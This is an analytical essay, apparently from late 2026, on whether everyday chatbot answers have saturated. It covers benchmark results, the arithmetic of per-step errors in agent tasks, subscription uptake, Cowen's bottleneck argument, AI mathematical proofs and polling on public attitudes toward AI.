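The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, builds tests out of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, people average 60%, and at least two people have solved each puzzle within two attempts. In April 2025 the foundation reported that o3 scored 2.9% at its medium setting. It had scored 53% on the first version, so a modest change in the puzzles was enough to make it fail almost all of them. The result counted against calling o3 AGI, but it is now out of date, since models have largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in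 2025. It also provides little evidence of whether answers to everyday questions, such as requests for recipes, have improved, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to solve abstract puzzles.

Marcus attributed such failures to how LLMs work. In his view, they do well when a prompt closely resembles their training data and often fail when it differs slightly. If he is right, everyday answers could stop improving well short of perfection because the models can't get better, and users' complaints about stalled progress would have some basis. Bill Benzon, on New Savanna (2026), objected that Cowen's new monograph ignores the debate over whether larger LLMs will be enough.

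Models still seemed to be improving in 2025. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter noted that GPT-5 was not much ahead of o3 on most benchmarks but had halved the score on a test of hallucinations. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a reader's comment and the test is not a sample of ordinary questions. Still, it is what we would expect if models were becoming more reliable at things they could already do. It would also mean that errors were still common enough in mid-2025 for halving them to matter.

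Readers of the same newsletter by Zvi disagreed about how often ChatGPT's reasoning mode still made errors. One considered hallucinations so rare that they were "not a thing", because the model read about 50 websites before answering. Another asked it to list all of Agatha Christie's novels with the murderer, their relationship to the victim, the weapon and the motive, and found mistakes in the answer.

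A model can answer nearly every single question about Agatha Christie's novels correctly and still usually make a mistake in a long list. Christie wrote 66 detective novels, so a list with four entries for each novel has 264 entries. If a model gets each entry right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will produce a flawless list only about 7% of the time. At 99.5%, it will do so about 27% of the time. Someone who asked for one murderer at a time would have trouble telling these two models apart.

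Small gains in accuracy may still change little for the user. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that if LLMs proved disappointing in practice, the most likely reason would be unreliability, because having to double-check every answer would limit their economic value. A person who checks every answer from a model that is wrong 3% of the time will probably keep checking when the figure falls to 1.5%. The larger benefit comes when checking is no longer worth the trouble, which requires much greater accuracy for a question about a tax return than for one about a taco.

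### When easy steps add up

The same arithmetic applies to any job made of many easy steps. If an AI completes each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, it finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. An AI that succeeds at 97% of steps finishes about 22% of 50-step jobs, and one that succeeds at 98.5% finishes about 47%. To detect the difference between them reliably, a user would need to give each AI about 1,530 single questions, or about 50 whole jobs.

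This assumes that failures are independent and that the AI never recovers from one, and neither is quite true. An AI may make all its mistakes on a few jobs of a kind it doesn't understand and do the rest correctly. It may also notice an error and fix it. The gain depends heavily on which of these happens.

| Assumption about errors | Jobs finished at 97% per step | Jobs finished at 98.5% per step | Gain |
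|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and any error is fatal | 22% | 47% | 25 points |
| Independent, but the AI repairs four in five | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
| All concentrated in the same few jobs | 97% | 98.5% | 1.5 points |

In the last row, the better AI is no easier to notice when users delegate the whole job than when they ask single questions. Real jobs probably fall somewhere between the rows.

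METR's work on long tasks suggests that errors don't all fall in the same few jobs. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) reports that the length of task a model completes half the time had been doubling about every seven months, perhaps faster recently. If errors at each step are independent, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an AI can complete half the time, from 23 at 97% accuracy per step to 46 at 98.5%. Steady progress on long tasks could therefore come from improvements that are barely noticeable on any single question. But longer tasks may also contain harder steps, and METR's are largely software tasks, so the trend can't show how much of the gain came from fewer errors on easy steps.

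People increasingly use models as agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains that products such as Codex and Claude Code do this by splitting a large project into a series of tasks that a model can handle. In 2026, the newsletter Normal Tech warned against dismissing AI companies' demonstrations of long-running agents as puffery, citing mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck or confused. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

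Whether users notice progress depends on which part of the work they are watching. Jeremy Yang describes a 2026 study that compared the AI company Perplexity's chat assistant with its agent on the same tasks. People using the agent spent less time carrying out the steps and more time setting goals, checking the results and asking for extensions. Yang calls this a move from operator to supervisor. A supervisor sees whether the whole job got done, and that is where small gains on each step are easiest to see. Because the study compared two products, it doesn't show that people noticed when the model inside the agent improved.

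A stronger model can also make a poor impression on an easy job. Raffel retells a story from Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to fix a simple bug in an app's interface. Fable built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, and after a great deal of computing it changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. If so, some of the remaining improvement on everyday work will come from the software around the model, as Cowen expected. But users will still get better results on easy tasks, which Mowshowitz said was possible.

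## What the claim implies for adoption and forecasts

If chatbots already answer most people's questions about as well as anyone could, few of those people have a reason to pay for a smarter model. In a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, before he made this argument, Cowen was amazed that so many people saw "no need to shell out $200" to try o1 pro for a month. His argument gives those people a good reason not to pay.

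Suppose someone asks ten everyday questions a day, and moving from a $20 monthly plan to a $200 one raises the share of full answers from 97% to 98.5%. That person gets four or five more full answers a month for an extra $180, or about $40 each. Someone who asks ten hard questions a day, and whose share rises from 20% to 60%, gets 120 more, at $1.50 each. The rates are hypothetical, but they show how two users can disagree about whether the expensive plan is worth the money without either being wrong about the model.

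### Who pays for a better model

Very few people bought the $200 plan at first. Search Engine Land cites card data in which the plan made up 5.8% of OpenAI's consumer sales on January 1, 2025, about a month after its launch, and the $20 plan made up the rest. If those are shares of revenue, the $200 plan had about one subscriber for every 160 on the $20 plan. Altman said the $200 plan was unprofitable, which suggests that its few subscribers asked a lot of questions.

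The cheaper subscriptions kept growing after October 2025, when Deutsche Bank analysts, working from payments in five European countries, wrote that OpenAI might be struggling to find new subscribers, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, out of 900 million weekly users. By December the combined total had passed 100 million out of 1.2 billion, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The paying share rose from about 6.6% to 8.3%, so more than nine in ten users still pay nothing.

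Some of that growth has little to do with wanting a smarter model. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI expected an $8 plan with advertisements to lift consumer subscribers to 122 million in 2026. People who accept advertisements to save $12 a month probably aren't looking for the best AI available.

People with harder problems seem more willing to pay for AI. Business clients brought in 40% of OpenAI's revenue in 2026, and its finance chief expected them to reach 50% by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics. Of the 181 who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% paid at least partly with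 their own money. One respondent feared that the academic job market would become a class struggle between those who could afford the most powerful models and those who couldn't.

### Bottlenecks and the half-point guess

Cowen also argues more broadly that better answers may not change much in the world if something other than intelligence is scarce. This argument would hold even if every answer could still be improved.

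Cowen explained this in an interview that Patel recorded at the Progress Conference in 2024 and released in January 2025. He described an economy with five inputs, one of which is intelligence. If intelligence suddenly becomes plentiful, the other four limit production more than before, and each further unit of intelligence is worth less. He noted that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it "is not scarce". He also guessed that government, healthcare, education and nonprofits make up about half of the US economy, and said that replacing institutions in these sectors that fail to use AI will take roughly 30 years.

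Drug development shows the difference between a bottleneck and a question that has reached its ceiling. Suppose that finding a drug takes five years, and that testing and approval take ten. An AI that finds drugs ten times as fast cuts the total from 15 years to 10.5, and one that finds them instantly cuts it to 10. The second AI is much better at a very hard problem, but patients get the drug only six months sooner.

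In his February 2025 post on slow take-off, Cowen added the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. As AI improves, the worst performers will be the people working with it. He told readers that they were "not smart enough to notice directly how much better o5 will be" than o3. On this account, users see little progress because they can't recognize or use a newer model's improvements, which is a different reason from the one he gave that September.

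Cowen therefore guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, though he called the figure "very much a guess". He was still using it in mid-2026, in Sana's podcast interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*. He cited the late 1990s as a precedent, because better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about the same amount then. He granted that AI is far better than 1990s software, but said the limit was how quickly people adopt it. He would raise his estimate at once if inefficient institutions rushed to build AI into their work.

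An extra half point of growth is easy to miss in any one year. If growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, the economy is about 16% larger after 30 years than it would have been, and about 22% larger after 40. That is a large gain, but it falls well short of the transformation of "the entire world" that Cowen described to Patel. In the Sana interview, he responds that growth statistics measure new things badly. A cure for pancreatic cancer would take the price of a cure from infinity to a finite sum, and nobody knows how to put that into a growth rate. This makes his forecast hard to test, because he expects the growth rate to leave out part of the largest benefits.

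Patel objected that China's economy had grown by about 10% a year for decades, so bottlenecks can be overcome quickly. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of around $200 a head. A country that poor can copy what richer countries already do, which the richest countries can't. Still, Patel's example counts against treating institutions as fixed, because China's growth accelerated after its government changed its policies.

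### Uses that did not exist before

Critics object that Cowen treats the demand for intelligence as fixed, much as people who think machines will use up all the jobs treat the amount of work as fixed. This is a little unfair as a reply to his bottleneck argument. Cowen argued that extra intelligence is worth less while other inputs stay the same, which can be true even if people's demand for intelligence isn't fixed. The objection is stronger against his claim about everyday questions, which depends on people continuing to ask much the same things.

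Some uses appeared only once models could handle them. In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that a few months earlier its author would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem. By September, the mathematician Baker (2026) was using AI to prove and formalise new theorems and to write software, according to *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. A study of mathematicians' prompts from 2023 would have missed this demand, because asking AI for such help then would have wasted their time.

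New demand can also come from ordinary life. In December 2026, OpenAI extended its "dots", assistants that run continuously, to everyone on the $20 plan. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot might notice that a television its owner bought has dropped in price by $300, check the store's policy and, with the owner's approval, start a refund request. No step is intellectually difficult, but the errand is long and requires access to the owner's accounts and very few mistakes, so assistants have a lot of room to improve at it.

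These uses are spreading from a small base. Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, more than tripled in the first two months of 2026 to 1.6 million, but ChatGPT had 900 million users, more than 500 for every Codex user. If such uses keep growing, Cowen's description of the typical user could be right for 2025 but a poor basis for forecasting 2030. He acknowledged this risk when he proposed his basket.

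### How much further gains will matter

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks that some everyday answers may have little room left to improve, but that AI could still bring large economic gains. In a 2026 post on Noahpinion, he repeated an earlier observation that talking to the leading mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" when discussing where to get lunch. Smith suggested that AI might surpass Tao at mathematics but never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing lunch, because the available data contain only so much information.

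Smith then gave three ways AI could still greatly raise productivity. First, companies can run as many copies of it as they have computers for, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. Second, AI can gather know-how that no single employee has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall, and Smith says nobody at Zeiss could explain how it does this. An AI with sensors throughout a factory might work out such techniques much faster. Third, AI may find what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities in nature that are too complicated for a person to grasp but still useful to engineers.

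Someone asking a chatbot about lunch would see none of this. Cowen can reply to the first point that extra copies face the same regulators and energy shortage. The point about know-how is harder for him to answer, because the slow spread of know-how between companies is one of the bottlenecks. But a factory would have to install the sensors and persuade its workers to let a machine record everything they do, which brings back the human obstacles that Cowen emphasises.

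Raffel is more concerned with cost. He cites Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models grows about fivefold each year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a level of ability that is expensive today will need an eighth of the computing power in two years. People whose questions are already easy for the best model can wait, because a cheap model will soon serve them just as well.

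If consumers won't pay for the next leading model, the money has to come from investors, advertising or customers with hard problems. Raffel doubts that ever larger models will remain worth their cost, and would rather see researchers shrink the good ones. If he is right, satisfied users could help cause a real slowdown, because their indifference to better models would leave developers with less money for training.

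### Telling saturation from a stall

A forecaster learns very little when someone who asks easy questions says ChatGPT seems no better than last year. Suppose 90% of such people would report no change if models were improving, and 95% would if models had stalled. A forecaster who started with even odds of a stall should raise the probability to only 51% after one such report. If the figures for programmers were 20% and 90%, one programmer's report of no change should raise it from 50% to 82%. Asking thousands more people with easy questions would help only if the forecaster somehow knew the 90% and the 95% precisely.

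Other evidence separates the two explanations better.

| Indicator | If easy questions are saturated but models are improving | If models have stalled | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmarks | Scores keep rising | Scores level off | Developers may train for the test |
| Blind comparisons, sorted by difficulty | New models win on hard questions and mostly draw on easy ones | New models mostly draw on both | Voters may miss a better answer |
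| Spending | Customers with hard problems pay extra for new models | Customers settle for older or cheaper ones | Prices and competition also affect sales |
| Length of tasks people delegate | Keeps growing | Levels off | Better software around a model can lengthen tasks too |

Unsolved problems make especially good benchmarks because there is no published solution for a model to memorise. In blind comparisons, LMArena found that models differ more on expert prompts, but it compared models available at the same time, so the result can't show whether progress has stopped. To test that, a researcher would have to compare each developer's new model with its previous one, using the same prompts and expert judges.

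Spending on one company's products can be a misleading measure of interest in AI. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Some of the business had gone to a competitor, but someone looking only at OpenAI might have mistaken the shortfall for fading interest in AI.

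### What happened in 2026

The clearest answer came from mathematics. In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity compared AI to an early graduate student. It quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was quite safe because he had seen no plausible example of an LLM producing a genuinely new idea. The blog didn't disagree, but warned that this could change quickly.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it released more than 700 solutions to other open problems. As Cowen had predicted, anyone who concluded that AI had stalled because its recipe answers hadn't changed was badly wrong.

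Cowen had also said in the Sana interview that models would probably solve many of the Millennium problems, and asked, "what do you do with that?" He doubted that the solutions would raise living standards much until people turned them into products. So far, the models' progress in mathematics fits his view that they can advance enormously on hard problems without changing most people's lives. It is weaker evidence about progress in fields such as law or medicine, where nobody can check an answer as rigorously as a proof.

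Mathematicians themselves noticed AI's progress. In an online survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% of those who answered the question said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The researchers warn that the survey was not rigorous. They shared it through colleagues and group chats, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and later answers might have been bleaker.

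The question was about careers, which can look worse for reasons other than better models. One respondent worried that administrators would choose $2,000 of AI use over a $40,000 postdoc even if the AI wasn't as good. But people whose own work is hard enough can see for themselves that models have improved, and other replies described this kind of direct experience. In one lab, members were working on a problem mostly without AI when a visiting student heard about it and privately sent the lab's head an AI-generated proof.

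In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, as reported by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. This suggests that most of the public doesn't think AI has stalled, but it doesn't show that they have noticed much progress. "Too fast" is a judgement about what the speed should be, so someone could consider AI's progress modest and still want less of it.

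The answers also barely changed in response to events. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, before any of that year's famous proofs. The two polls offered different options, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the public was tracking what models could do. A YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* came closer to measuring perceived progress. It found that 51% of Americans said AI was moving faster than they had expected, though this result also depends on what they had expected.

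Many people who answer polls about AI can't be relying on their own questions to it, because they don't ask any. In November 2025, 38% of US adults never used AI for personal activities, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 46% of non-users and 47% of light users viewed AI negatively, compared with 34% of heavy users. The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed about the AP-NORC poll for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) talked about work and politics. A truck driver in Minnesota imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and a science teacher in Utah was frustrated that the president opposed regulation.

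This is awkward for Cowen's conclusion, which depends on people judging AI mainly by the answers they get themselves. They may well judge their chatbot by its answers but form their view of AI from the news, their jobs and what they fear will happen to them. A poll could check this by asking the same people whether their chatbot's answers had improved over the past year, how quickly they thought AI was advancing, and what they used the chatbot for. If Cowen is right about everyday answers, most people with easy questions would report little improvement, even if they also thought AI was advancing alarmingly fast.

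In September 2025, Cowen predicted that people would complain that AI was failing them. The polls a year later fit better with what he had told Patel, that opposition would grow once AI began to change what the world looks like. In the Sana interview, he recalled once saying, half-jokingly, that we will know the AI revolution is going really well "when people start hating it".
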